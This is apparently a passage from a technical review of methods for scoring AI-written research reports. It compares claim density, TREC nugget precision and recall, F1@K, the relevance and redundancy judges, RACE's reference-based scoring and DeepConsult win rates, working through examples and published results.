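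To see what the shorter answers had lost, the researchers took eight questions, three models and eight restrictions, which gave 192 pairs of answers. GPT-4o listed between 11 and 20 claims in each unrestricted answer, then checked which of them were also in the restricted one, in any wording. The share of claims that survived is the claim coverage. The length retention is the length of the restricted answer as a share of the original length. The length-coverage gap is the difference between the two:

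$$\text{gap} = \text{length retention} - \text{claim coverage}$$

A positive gap means the answer lost a larger share of its claims than of its words, so it became less dense, and a negative gap means it became denser.

| Model | Length retention | Claim coverage | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.2% | 53.9% | +5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 57.4% | +3.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26.9% | 38.2% | −11.3 |
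| Average | 49.0% | 49.8% | −0.8 |

Qwen's shortened answers omitted 62% of the original claims, yet they would look like an improvement on density alone because they had about 1.4 times as many of those claims per word. Ten evaluators with training in science or engineering, who didn't know which answers had been shortened, rated them lower than the originals. Across 320 pairs from Qwen, ratings fell by 47% for comprehensiveness, 44% for helpfulness and 32% for readability.

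The gap can't replace the two figures behind it. A careful trim that keeps 90% of the words and 95% of the claims has a gap of −5 points, and so does an edit that discards almost everything, keeping 5% of the words and 10% of the claims.

When bullet points and lists were banned, the answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims. Measuring claims per token would have shown this loss because the answers were nearly as long as before.

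The claim analysis probably makes the shortened answers look somewhat denser than they were. GPT-4o had a limit of 20 claims per answer, so it may have left out minor points from the longer originals. It also both listed and matched the claims. The answers were short explanations without citations, and the models shortened them because of a restriction on wording. A model trying to be concise might choose better what to keep.

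### Whether experts prefer denser reports

A literature search found no study that tests supported claims per token against experts' choices between research reports. Du and colleagues compared RACE with human judgments of whole reports, but for FACT they had people check only its individual decisions about whether a claim was supported. Among short answers, Jahan and colleagues found that people somewhat preferred those with a higher share of content-carrying words, a much cruder measure than supported claims per token.

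The closest existing measure for research reports is contribution per token, from *Dr. Bench*. It divides an overall score for quality, focus and trustworthy sources by all the tokens the system produced. *Dr. Bench* describes this as measuring information density, but the total includes reasoning tokens, which the reader never sees. A model that used more reasoning tokens to write the same report would score lower. Contribution per token is therefore a better measure of how much computation a report takes than of how much reading it takes.

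Contribution per token also mostly ranks systems by how few tokens they use. Across the 13 systems in the study, the highest overall score was less than twice the lowest, while average token use varied by a factor of 25. GPT-4o Search Preview, which averaged 1,005 tokens, had the highest contribution per token but ranked ninth by overall score. OpenAI's o3 research agent ranked third by overall score but last by contribution per token, with 25,038 tokens. A density based on report length could have the same problem if reports differ much more in length than in content.

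A direct test would estimate how much experts value claims and how much they dislike length as two separate effects. One model for the probability that they prefer Report A is

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma\left(a \ln\frac{C_A}{C_B} - b \ln\frac{L_A}{L_B}\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of supported claims, $L$ is the length in tokens, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability, as in the AlpacaEval regression. Ranking reports by density assumes that $a$ and $b$ are equal, so that doubling both claims and length makes no difference to the reader. In the earlier example, B has twice as many claims as A in four times the length, so the model predicts that experts would prefer A only if $b$ is more than half of $a$. If $b$ turned out to be close to zero, experts would hardly mind length, and density would be the wrong thing to measure.

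### Importance, explanation and terse lists

A count treats every claim as equally important, so a drug's approval date adds as much as a warning about a fatal interaction. Two studies weight the content instead. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures what share of the relevant facts an answer includes, giving more credit for important ones. *Super Research* (2026) gives the least weight to specific data points, more to intermediate reasoning, and the most to overall conclusions. An evaluator could weight a report's supported claims similarly and divide the total weight by the report's length. But someone would have to decide which points matter for each question, which amounts to writing a rubric, so the weighted density would depend on the same judgements as a coverage score.

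Explanations also take more words than lists. Someone who takes iron tablets might read this.

> Tea, coffee, milk and antacids reduce iron absorption.

Or they might read this.

> Tea reduces iron absorption because its tannins bind to iron in the gut, so leaving an hour between the tablet and the tea avoids most of the problem.

The first sentence makes four claims in eight words. The second makes three claims in 28 words, so its density per word is less than a quarter as high, but only the second gives the reader a reason and a recommendation. If the evaluator excludes recommendations, or counts the causal explanation as a single claim, the second sentence scores even lower.

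This matters more if developers train agents to increase density. An agent can raise a report's density by deleting its least dense sentence, and it can repeat this until only the densest sentence is left. Before then, it would have cut the transitions, caveats and explanations that connect one fact to the next.

Requiring a minimum coverage score would stop an agent from deleting everything, though the agent could still replace explanations with lists. Fixing the length also prevents an agent from gaining by writing less, because among reports of exactly 1,200 tokens, the densest is the one with the most supported claims. The agent can still gain by filling the space with dates, populations and other facts that are easy to source.

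## Scores that penalise length, irrelevance and repetition

Ranking reports by density can favour incomplete reports, while ranking them by coverage can favour padded ones. Some evaluators try to avoid both problems by crediting content and deducting for excess text in a single score. Others report the excess separately from coverage. Either way, they have to decide which text is excess, and background, caveats and summaries are easy to misjudge.

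### A length allowance for each fact

An early score of this kind comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test their systems on the same questions. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a pilot with questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" For each question, an assessor listed the facts, or "nuggets", that an answer might contain and marked the ones a good answer must include as "vital".

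Recall is the share of the vital facts that an answer includes. Recall alone isn't enough, because a system could get full marks by returning the entire document collection. Precision should be the share of the answer's facts that are on the list, but assessors in an earlier trial had found it unworkable to count every fact. Voorhees therefore based precision on length, which she called a crude approximation.

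An answer earns an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each listed fact it includes, vital or not. If the answer fits within its allowance, precision is 1. If it is longer, with length $L$ and allowance $A$,

$$\text{precision} = 1 - \frac{L - A}{L} = \frac{A}{L}$$

Since $A$ is 100 times the number of matched facts, precision is the number of matched facts per 100 characters, capped at 1. Once a text has one matched fact per 100 characters, shortening it further doesn't raise its precision.

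That maximum protects short explanations. The sentence about leaving an hour between an iron tablet and a cup of tea is 123 characters long. If the assessor had listed the sentence's three claims, it would have an allowance of 300 characters and a precision of 1, the same as the bare list of things that reduce iron absorption. A plain density ratio scores the explanation far below the list.

The final score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

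$$F_\beta = \frac{(\beta^2 + 1)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A higher $\beta$ gives recall more weight. The pilot used 5, which Voorhees called arbitrary, and TREC used 3 the following year (Voorhees, *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*).

Suppose an answer includes eight of ten vital facts and two optional ones. It has a recall of 0.8 and an allowance of 1,000 characters. If the answer is 1,000 characters long, its precision is 1, and if it is 3,000 characters long, its precision is one third.

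| Weight on recall | Score at 1,000 characters | Score at 3,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| $\beta = 3$ | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| $\beta = 5$ | 0.81 | 0.76 |

With $\beta$ at 5, tripling the length without adding any listed facts lowers the score by only 0.05, which is too little to detect reliably. In TREC 2003, which also set $\beta$ to 5, two systems had to differ by 0.1 over 50 questions for assessors to be 95% confident that one was better.

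The score also allows a lot of extra text when that text leads to a new fact. With $\beta$ at 3, the 1,000-character answer could add a ninth vital fact and grow to 2,475 characters before its score fell below 0.82.

In the pilot, the choice of $\beta$ affected how the systems ranked. System G, which averaged 165 characters per answer, ranked fourth of eight with $\beta$ at 5. When Voorhees lowered $\beta$, G rose to first, while system B, which averaged 1,237 characters, fell from sixth to last. The ranking with $\beta$ at 5 agreed with the assessors' overall impressions about the best two and worst two systems, but the test had only 25 questions.

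The two heat pump answers both have full coverage, and if the three rubric items are the vital facts, each answer has an allowance of 300 characters. The concise answer has about 280 characters and scores 1, while the padded one has about 670 and scores 0.89. Repeating the point about energy prices adds length without raising the allowance, because assessors mark each fact only once. The sentence about radiator designs also adds length without raising the allowance.

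The false claim that heat pumps burn refrigerant lowers the score no more than a true but irrelevant sentence of the same length. A summary, or a caveat that the assessor didn't list, lowers it as much as padding does. Optional facts reduce this problem slightly, because they add to the length allowance without affecting recall, but someone has to think of them in advance.

### Length in later TREC evaluations

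Later TREC evaluations kept the lists of facts but handled length differently. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes a newer method in which a language model writes the list and labels each fact "vital" or "okay". *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) applies this method and scores answers only on how many of the listed facts they contain, so extra text does not lower the score.

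*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a 2,000-character limit for reports on some topics. The score is the harmonic mean of nugget coverage and sentence support (the share of sentences backed by their citations). Assessors found a listed fact in 9,485 of 24,399 report sentences, or 39%. A sentence without one doesn't lower the score if its citation supports it, but it takes up space that a listed fact could have used.

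*Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025), which covers reports based on Chinese, Persian and Russian documents, excludes sentences labelled neutral from its precision calculation. The organisers allow some extra information without penalty because systems and assessors may disagree about which facts are crucial. This avoids penalising useful background, but some padding will also go unpenalised.

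### F1@K and the choice of K

In 2024, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced F1@K along with the SAFE fact checker. It limits the reward for extra facts, but it doesn't charge for extra words. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, it is usually impossible to list every fact that an ideal long answer should contain. The evaluator instead chooses a number $K$ of supported facts that counts as enough. For an answer with $S$ supported and $N$ unsupported claims,

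$$P = \frac{S}{S + N} \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

and the score is 0 if $S$ is 0. Once an answer has $K$ supported facts, further facts no longer raise its recall.

The value of $K$ can reverse a ranking.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 24 | 48 |
| Unsupported claims | 2 | 12 |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| F1@K with K = 24 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
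| F1@K with K = 48 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

The answers tie at $K = 28$, and B wins at any higher value. An evaluator who thinks a good answer needs 24 facts and one who thinks it needs 30 would therefore pick different winners.

Evaluators often set $K$ from the models' own answers. *VERISCORE* (2024) uses the median number of facts across all the models' answers in a subject area, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. A model's score can then change because of what other models wrote. For example, if a third answer has 20 supported claims, the median is 24 and A wins, but if it has 60, the median is 48 and B wins.

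Long answers tend to contain a larger share of errors, which lowers their precision. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), the precision of generated biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. But this only weakly deters padding, because if the biographies at both lengths reached $K$, they would score 0.97 and 0.95.

Adding trivial facts can raise the score. If B adds 12 true but trivial claims, its precision rises from 0.80 to 0.83 and its F1@24 from 0.89 to 0.91. F1@K penalises padding only when it contains unsupported claims, so it doesn't penalise wordy phrasing or irrelevant facts. It can also penalise a sound inference that no single source states.

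Some researchers use a list of facts instead of guessing $K$. *Precise Information Control* gives the model a set of claims to include and sets $K$ to the number of claims. This works only when the evaluator knows exactly what the answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* calls fixed targets "inherently brittle" because the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the reader wants. It builds the list of facts for its recall score by retrieving documents on the question, extracting facts from them, and having a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic.

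*Beyond Precision* also divides the number of claims in the answers by the number of reference facts. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per reference fact, with 44.4% recall and 28.6% precision. GPT-4o mini made 5.2, with nearly the same recall (42.6%) and 38.6% precision. Gemini's longer answers contained many more claims but hardly any more of the reference facts. The comparison is somewhat harsh, though, because a true claim counts as unsupported if the retrieved documents don't mention it.

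For research reports, *Beyond Single-shot Writing* adapts VeriScore to check each claim against its cited sources. It measures completeness with a rubric for each question instead of assuming that a certain number of claims is enough.

### Paragraphs that do not address the question

In ScholarQA-CS2, which Hwang and colleagues tested, the judge scores answer relevance by reading the whole report and flagging every paragraph that doesn't directly address the question. If it flags two out of ten paragraphs, the score is 0.8.

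This measure could catch a report like the 12,000-token one about simulating an electric field, which was mostly about other topics. But it can flag only whole paragraphs. If the padded heat pump answer is a single paragraph, it probably scores 1, because the paragraph addresses the question. An agent could hide a tangent by merging it into a relevant paragraph. The measure also ignores paragraph length, so a flagged paragraph of 30 words lowers the score as much as one of 300.

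Repetition can raise answer relevance. If the ten-paragraph report repeats four of its relevant paragraphs, 12 of its 14 paragraphs are relevant, and the score rises from 0.80 to 0.86.

The penalty for irrelevance is also mild, because answer relevance is only a quarter of the final score. Adding five irrelevant paragraphs to 15 relevant ones lowers relevance from 1 to 0.75 and the final score by about 0.06. If those paragraphs also met two more items on an eight-item rubric with equal weights, the gain in coverage would cancel the loss.

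Background is the hardest material to score for relevance. A paragraph that defines a technical term may not directly address the question, and a specialist can skip it, but a newcomer needs it to understand the answer. Experts and the judge often disagreed when they compared reports on relevance.

*CogGen* (2026) is more lenient. Its judge rates relevance from 1 to 5 and is told not to penalise background, context, explanations of methods or descriptions of data sources, but only text that is off topic or repeats the same points verbatim several times. This protects background that newcomers may need, but a report could also open with a page of generic background, or make the same point three times in different words, without losing marks.

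### Repetition between paragraphs

DeepResearch-ReportEval, the evaluation framework in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, scores repetition separately. Agents often reuse a few sources in several sections with slightly different wording, and the paper argues that a judge reading the whole report tends to miss this. The framework therefore has its judge, GPT-4o, compare two paragraphs at a time.

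The judge gives each pair of paragraphs a score from 0, if almost everything is repeated, to 4, if there is almost no repetition. Under the instructions, rephrased viewpoints and reused data count as repetition, but a paragraph that extends another does not. The report's redundancy score is the average of these scores, so a higher score means less repetition. To save computation, the researchers compare at most 30 pairs per report. They leave out the first and last paragraphs, where some repetition is acceptable.

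Averaging over pairs hides a lot of repetition. Suppose the middle of a report has nine different paragraphs, each of which appears twice. These 18 paragraphs make 153 pairs, of which only nine are duplicates. If the duplicates score 0 and all other pairs score 4, the average is

$$\frac{144 \times 4 + 9 \times 0}{153} \approx 3.76$$

Half of this text is redundant, yet it scores above the averages of all four commercial agents in the paper, which ranged from 3.15 to 3.71. Comparing only 30 random pairs gives the same score on average, but could miss every duplicate. An evaluator could instead compare each paragraph with all the earlier ones and keep its lowest score. The nine copies would then score 0 and the nine originals 4, for an average of 2.

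The evidence that the judge's scores match people's is limited. Three experts scored 120 reports, and the researchers adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores were close to the experts' averages. The final difference was 0.31 points on average, but they measured it on the same 120 reports, so the difference could be larger on new ones.

A difference of 0.31 is also larger than it sounds, because most scores are probably near the top of the scale. If the experts' averages were spread evenly between 3 and 4, a judge that gave every report 3.5 would differ from them by only 0.25 on average. A correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' would show whether the judge can tell repetitive reports from those that aren't.

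The framework's 61.1% agreement with expert rankings covers quality and redundancy together, so it doesn't show how well the redundancy score works by itself.

The judge's instructions are inconsistent about reused examples. They say that using the same example to explain different concepts isn't repetition. But the model answer for a sample pair deducts a point because both paragraphs use the Boston Marathon, one to discuss physical endurance and the other mental resilience.

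The method also misses repetition within a paragraph and padding that isn't repetitive. A report with 20 paragraphs on 20 unrelated subjects would get a perfect 4. But it can penalise useful repetition, such as a summary that takes up several paragraphs or a short recap at the end of a long section.

*TVIR* (2026) has its judge rate the whole report's conciseness and redundancy from 1 to 10. The judge checks for generic phrases, repeated points and sections whose content doesn't justify their length. These checks cover padding that comparing paragraphs would miss, but scoring relies on the judge retaining text from thousands of words earlier, the weakness that the pairwise method is meant to avoid.

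### Brevity penalties

A brevity penalty compares the length of a text with that of a reference. In machine translation, where the term is common, it lowers the score of output that is too short. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses it to lower the score of output that is too long. Its benchmark, OrderProbe, gives a model the scrambled characters of a four-character Chinese, Japanese or Korean expression. The model must restore the order and explain the meaning in one line.

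Kang and colleagues had noticed that models write long explanations to include as many keywords as possible. Their information density score is

$$\text{information density} = \text{brevity penalty} \times \text{ROUGE precision}$$

ROUGE precision is the share of the words or phrases in the explanation that also appear in the reference. The brevity penalty lowers the score if the explanation is longer than the reference without adding enough meaning. The paper doesn't give a formula for the penalty, so it's unclear how far extra length lowers the score.

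Information density can fall even when success on the main task rises. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned step by step, it restored the correct order in 41.6% of cases, up from 30.5%, but its information density fell from 0.540 to 0.246. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures.

Word overlap is a reasonable check on a one-line definition, but much less so on a research report. If the reference has "insulate the house first" and the report puts it as "fitting loft and wall insulation before anything else", the two phrases share no words, so the report would get no credit for the advice unless the program treats "insulate" and "insulation" as the same word. The score would penalise a long digression, but also any caveat, explanation or new finding that isn't in the reference. A report could score well by copying the reference's wording.

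### The price of excess text

When an evaluator combines coverage and concision in one score, the formula determines how much excess text lowers that score. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), which tests solutions to engineering problems, states the penalty explicitly. A judge rates each solution from 0 to 10 on both coverage and concision. Each point below 10 on either scale deducts 10% from the final score, up to a maximum of 50% per scale. Losing a point for wordiness therefore lowers the score as much as losing a point for leaving out part of the answer. Equal penalties may suit a calculation, but not a question about drug interactions, where including a warning is worth the extra length.

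The averages for the four agents in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* show how much the price matters. Both scores run from 0 to 4.

| Agent | Length in tokens | Comprehensiveness | Redundancy score (higher means less repetition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.80 | 3.50 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.65 | 3.15 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.57 | 3.52 |
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.16 | 3.71 |

If both scores have equal weight, Perplexity averages 3.44 and Gemini 3.40. If comprehensiveness counts three times as much, Gemini leads by 3.53 to 3.30. Reporting the two scores separately lets readers choose the weights based on whether a missing point or a repeated one would be the bigger problem for them.

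## Scoring a report against a reference report

A judge that grades one report at a time has no fixed standard for what deserves a seven or a nine. An evaluator can set a standard by also giving the judge a reference report on the same question. The reference stays the same for every agent, so the scores show how each agent's report compares with it. The best-known such method is RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation), which Du and colleagues developed for DeepResearch Bench.

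### How RACE works

The judge, originally Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades reports on four dimensions: comprehensiveness (covering the key areas), insight (analysing causes, effects and trends), instruction following (staying on topic and answering the question) and readability (clear structure and fluent language). It grades reports without their citations, which the benchmark checks separately with FACT.

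The judge first reads the question and assigns each dimension a weight. It does this several times, and RACE averages the weights. For a question about whether to invest in electric vehicle charging in the suburbs, the instructions give example weights of 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.35 for insight, 0.20 for instruction following and 0.15 for readability.

The judge then writes criteria for each dimension, with weights that add up to 1. In another example from the instructions, the question is how remote work affects commercial property in large American cities. The criteria for comprehensiveness include the effects on offices, shops and industrial space (0.20) and the differences between cities (0.15). The judge sets the criteria and weights from the question alone, so neither report can influence them.

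Next, the judge reads the target report and the reference report together. For each criterion, it writes a short comparison and gives each report a mark from 0 to 10. The weighted averages of these marks are $T$ for the target and $R$ for the reference, and the final score is

$$\text{RACE score} = 100 \times \frac{T}{T + R}$$

Du and colleagues first tried grading each report by itself, but the judge tended to give every report high marks, which hid real differences in quality. Suppose it gives two reports 8.6 and 8.4. If it compares each of them with the same reference, criterion by criterion, it may instead give them 8.5 and 6.5 because the second covers much less.

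### Converting scores back into marks

A target that earns the same marks as its reference scores 50. A target that earns 10% more scores 1.1/2.1, or 52.4. To work backwards from a score $S$, divide it by what is left of 100:

$$\frac{T}{R} = \frac{S}{100 - S}$$

OpenAI's agent scored 46.98 in the original study, so it earned 46.98/53.02, or about 89%, of the reference's marks. The table lists this percentage for all four research agents. The percentages are approximate because each score is an average over 100 questions.

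| Agent | RACE score | Share of the reference's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.88 | 96% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.98 | 89% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.25 | 73% |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.24 | 67% |

The formula makes differences between reports look smaller than they are. OpenAI's agent leads Grok by 6.7 points on the RACE scale, but that gap is worth about 21% of the reference's marks. Du and colleagues liken RACE scores of 45 and 50 to human scores of 90 and 100, which understates the difference, because a target that scores 45 has earned only 82% of the reference's marks.

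### Trading readability for coverage

RACE has no separate dimension for length or concision. Padding can lower a report's readability score, but readability often has a low weight. The invented example below uses the weights from the question about electric vehicle charging.

| Dimension | Weight | Reference | Longer report | Shorter report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
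| Insight | 0.35 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Weighted average | | 8 | 8.075 | 7.925 |
| RACE score | | | 50.2 | 49.8 |

With these weights, one mark for comprehensiveness counts as much as two for readability. The longer report therefore scores higher overall than the reference, even though it gains one mark for comprehensiveness and loses one and a half for readability.

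The same trade-off occurs in real results. In the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese technology company Meituan compares its own research agent with three commercial agents.

| Agent | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Instruction following | Readability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 56.21 | 56.48 | 55.18 | 49.96 | 55.25 |
| ChatGPT | 55.41 | 55.82 | 54.99 | 51.51 | 54.95 |
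| Claude | 53.71 | 53.87 | 53.59 | 51.35 | 53.43 |
| Gemini | 49.47 | 50.73 | 50.88 | 49.28 | 50.21 |

LongCat came first overall, although ChatGPT and Claude wrote more readable reports. Meituan's researchers acknowledge that LongCat's reports can be "lengthy, dense, or repetitive". Applying the weights from the charging example to LongCat's four scores gives 55.2, close to the published 55.25, so readability probably has an average weight of around 0.15 across the benchmark. If all four dimensions had equal weight, LongCat and ChatGPT would practically tie, at 54.46 and 54.43.

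More research can also make a report slightly harder to read. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent collects notes and another writes the report from them. On ten questions, the first agent worked for three, five or ten rounds. With more rounds, the reports became longer and had more citations, and their scores rose for everything except readability, which peaked at 51.93 after five rounds and fell to 51.66 after ten.

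That drop is too small to mean much with ten questions. Readability fell more on a question about the world's top insurance companies, from 59.32 after three rounds to 54.79 after ten. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a denser, more technical style and found that a rewriting step can restore readability without losing coverage. But a developer looking only at the overall RACE score has little reason to add that step.

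### Agreement with experts

To validate RACE, Du and colleagues used the benchmark's 50 Chinese questions, with reports from four agents on each. For each question, three experts in the subject scored every report as a whole and on each dimension. They received only basic guidance so that the researchers' views would not sway them. More than 70 people with master's degrees took part, and nobody worked on more than three questions.

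The experts spent about an hour and a half on each question, or 22 minutes per report. Du and colleagues estimate elsewhere in the paper that a thorough review of one report takes 30 to 60 minutes, so some of the experts probably skimmed.

Each of the 50 questions had four reports, which make six pairs, so there were 300 pairs in total. RACE gave the higher score to the report the experts preferred 71.3% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 68.4% of the time. With 300 pairs, the 71.3% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the study doesn't show that RACE agrees with experts more often than they agree with one another.

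The two figures also may not measure the same thing. According to the paper, the 71.3% compares RACE with the average score of three experts, which is a steadier target than one expert's score. But some other agreement rates in the same table cannot come from 300 comparisons. For example, 58.89% is 530 out of 900, which suggests that Du and colleagues either compared RACE with each expert separately or averaged three runs. If they compared it with each expert, the two figures do measure the same thing.

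RACE's average scores for the agents had a correlation of 0.995 with the experts' averages, but there were only four agents, and a plain prompt asking for a score reached 0.989. On individual questions, the average correlation was 0.60 for RACE and 0.40 for the plain prompt. Even these figures exclude 13 of the 50 questions, on which the experts' scores for the same report varied more than the scores between reports.

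The test didn't cover the benchmark's English questions.

### What the reference adds

Du and colleagues also removed or changed parts of RACE one at a time and measured agreement with the experts again.

| Version | Pairwise agreement with experts | Average correlation on individual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.9% | 0.40 |
| RACE without a reference | 66.6% | 0.58 |
| RACE with the same criteria for every question | 68.3% | 0.58 |
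| RACE with the two reports in reverse order | 69.6% | 0.57 |
| RACE without weights | 71.1% | 0.59 |
| Full RACE | 71.3% | 0.60 |

The reference raised agreement by 4.8 percentage points, or about 14 of the 300 pairs. RACE without a reference was 7.7 points better than the plain prompt and accounted for most of the improvement in correlation, so an evaluator without a reference can still gain a lot by using detailed criteria.

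Changing the order of the reports took away 1.8 points, more than a third of the gain from adding the reference. An evaluator could grade each pair in both orders and average the results, but that would double the cost, which was about $0.13 per question with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

Removing the weights barely changed how often RACE agreed with the experts (71.1% of pairs without them), so this study gives no good reason to count readability less than comprehensiveness. The choice of weights can still change the order of systems with close scores, such as LongCat and ChatGPT.

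All the versions with a reference used reports from the same agent, so the experiment can't show whether a weaker reference or one written by an expert would work as well.

### Who writes the reference

Du and colleagues took their references from reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had written by April 2025. Google's model also judged the reports entered in the benchmark, and new reports from the same agent came first with a score of 48.88.

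Gemini's score is close to 50 mainly because the agent's new reports were scored against its own earlier ones. It would be exactly 50 if the new reports and the references earned equal marks. The score may be 1.1 points lower because Du and colleagues chose particularly good reports as references, because Google changed the agent, or because the order of the two reports in the prompt affected the marks.

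The win probably isn't due to the judge favoring its own model's writing. The benchmark's official leaderboard now uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's agent still leads OpenAI's original agent, 49.98 to 47.84. But the references are still Gemini's, so reports that resemble them could still have an advantage.

Such an advantage could arise only if the reference affected the marks the judge gives each target. If it didn't, the target with more marks would always have the higher score on a given question. But the judge reads both reports together, so the reference can change the standard it applies to the target.

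Suppose someone asks how to heat an old house, and the reference recommends insulation followed by a heat pump. Another report recommends a smaller heat pump with the existing gas boiler as a backup, and gives sound reasons and costs. Both reports meet the criterion of offering a practical plan. But after reading several pages about insulation in the reference, the judge may treat the other report's short discussion of it as an omission. The judge would then be using the reference as an extra checklist and marking down a valid alternative for being different.

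Writing the criteria in advance reduces this risk, but the judge still has to decide how well each report meets them. An evaluator could test for the problem by grading the same reports against references from two different agents. If the two rankings differed, they would depend partly on the choice of reference.

### A developer's own reports as references

The problem is more serious when developers use their own agent's reports as references. Jin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDisCo*, describe a research agent built at Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social platform Rednote. They also created GALA, a set of 100 questions about everyday life based on what Rednote users had browsed, such as how to avoid the crowds at a Hong Kong Disneyland event. They graded reports with RACE, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and AgentDisCo's reports as references.

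| Agent | Overall | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Instruction following | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDisCo (reference) | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| AgentDisCo with tuned search | 50.58 | 50.41 | 51.24 | 50.16 | 49.85 |
| Doubao | 49.82 | 50.87 | 47.42 | 50.65 | 50.86 |
| Qwen | 46.69 | 45.38 | 45.36 | 47.23 | 49.56 |
| OpenAI | 45.88 | 45.37 | 42.88 | 48.04 | 47.72 |

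AgentDisCo is the reference, so it has 50 in every column by definition. Jin and colleagues conclude that it consistently outperforms the commercial agents, but Doubao, from ByteDance, beat it on three of the four dimensions and came second overall only because it did worse on insight. Doubao trailed by 0.18 points overall, much less than the 1.1 points by which Gemini's new reports fell short of its old ones on DeepResearch Bench. A fresh set of AgentDisCo reports might well score below Doubao's.

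The choice of questions could add to AgentDisCo's advantage. Jin and colleagues kept only questions whose answers depend on content from Rednote users. AgentDisCo's score rose to 51.02 when it searched Rednote instead of using its default search. This is reasonable evidence that access to Rednote helps with such questions, but weak evidence about which agent writes better reports.

### When the target is better than the reference

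A RACE score can exceed 50, but it has a ceiling that depends on the reference. The target can earn at most 10, so its score can't be higher than

$$100 \times \frac{10}{10 + R}$$

A perfect target scores 55.6 if the reference earns 8, but only 52.6 if the reference earns 9. The same report would therefore score lower on a question with a better reference.

The highest score on the official leaderboard in September 2026 was 55.99, which means the agent's marks were about 1.27 times the references' marks. Since the agent's marks can't exceed 10, the references must have averaged at most about 7.9 when the judge compared them with the agent's reports.

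The judge can also mark the same reference differently depending on the report beside it, perhaps giving it 8 beside a weak report and 7 beside a strong one. A strong target's final score would then rise both because its own marks are high and because the reference's marks are lower. Evaluators could detect this by publishing $T$ and $R$ along with the final score.

They could also replace an outdated reference with a better one, but this would make old and new scores hard to compare. Suppose an agent's report earns 1.27 times as many marks as the old reference, and the new reference earns 1.2 times as many. If the marks are otherwise unaffected, the same report's ratio falls to 1.06 and its score drops from 56 to about 51.5.

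### DeepConsult

DeepConsult, which Abel Lim and colleagues released in 2025, also uses a fixed report for each question, but counts wins, ties and losses against it. It has 103 questions, mostly about business and consulting, and the fixed reports come from OpenAI's research agent. GPT-4.1 is the judge, and according to Zhu and colleagues, it compares reports on instruction following, comprehensiveness, completeness and writing quality. Two of these four dimensions reward coverage, so DeepConsult may favour long reports at least as much as RACE does.

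The table combines results from Jin and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues. The average score is out of 10, and a score of 5 means the report is as good as the baseline.

| Agent | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (baseline) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5.00 |
| Doubao | 30.0% | 40.4% | 29.7% | 5.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 61.3% | 31.1% | 7.6% | 6.70 |
| AgentDisCo with tuned search | 56.9% | 32.5% | 10.7% | 6.86 |
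| FS-Researcher with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.9% | 16.0% | 9.1% | 7.62 |

Win rates and average scores can rank agents differently. Gemini's agent won more often than AgentDisCo and lost less often, but AgentDisCo had the higher average score, presumably because it won by larger margins. A win rate counts a narrow win the same as a clear one, and in an average, a few large wins can offset frequent small losses. Publishing both gives readers a better idea of how reliable the agent is.

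The win rate probably counts separate judgements on each dimension rather than whole reports. Gemini's exact percentages correspond to 250 wins, 127 ties and 31 losses, which add up to 408, or four judgements on each of 102 questions. If so, Gemini could have won 61% of the judgements without writing the better report on 61% of the questions.

DeepConsult also becomes less informative as agents improve. Once most agents beat the baseline on nearly every question, their win rates will all be close to 100%, and only the average score will distinguish them.

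### DeepResearch Bench in September 2026

The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* reproduces the official DeepResearch Bench leaderboard from 14 September 2026. ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch was first with 55.99, followed by cellcog-max with 55.78 and SPIA DeepResearch with 55.12. Ten agents scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 49.98. LongCat's 55.25 would have put it third, but it was not an official entry.

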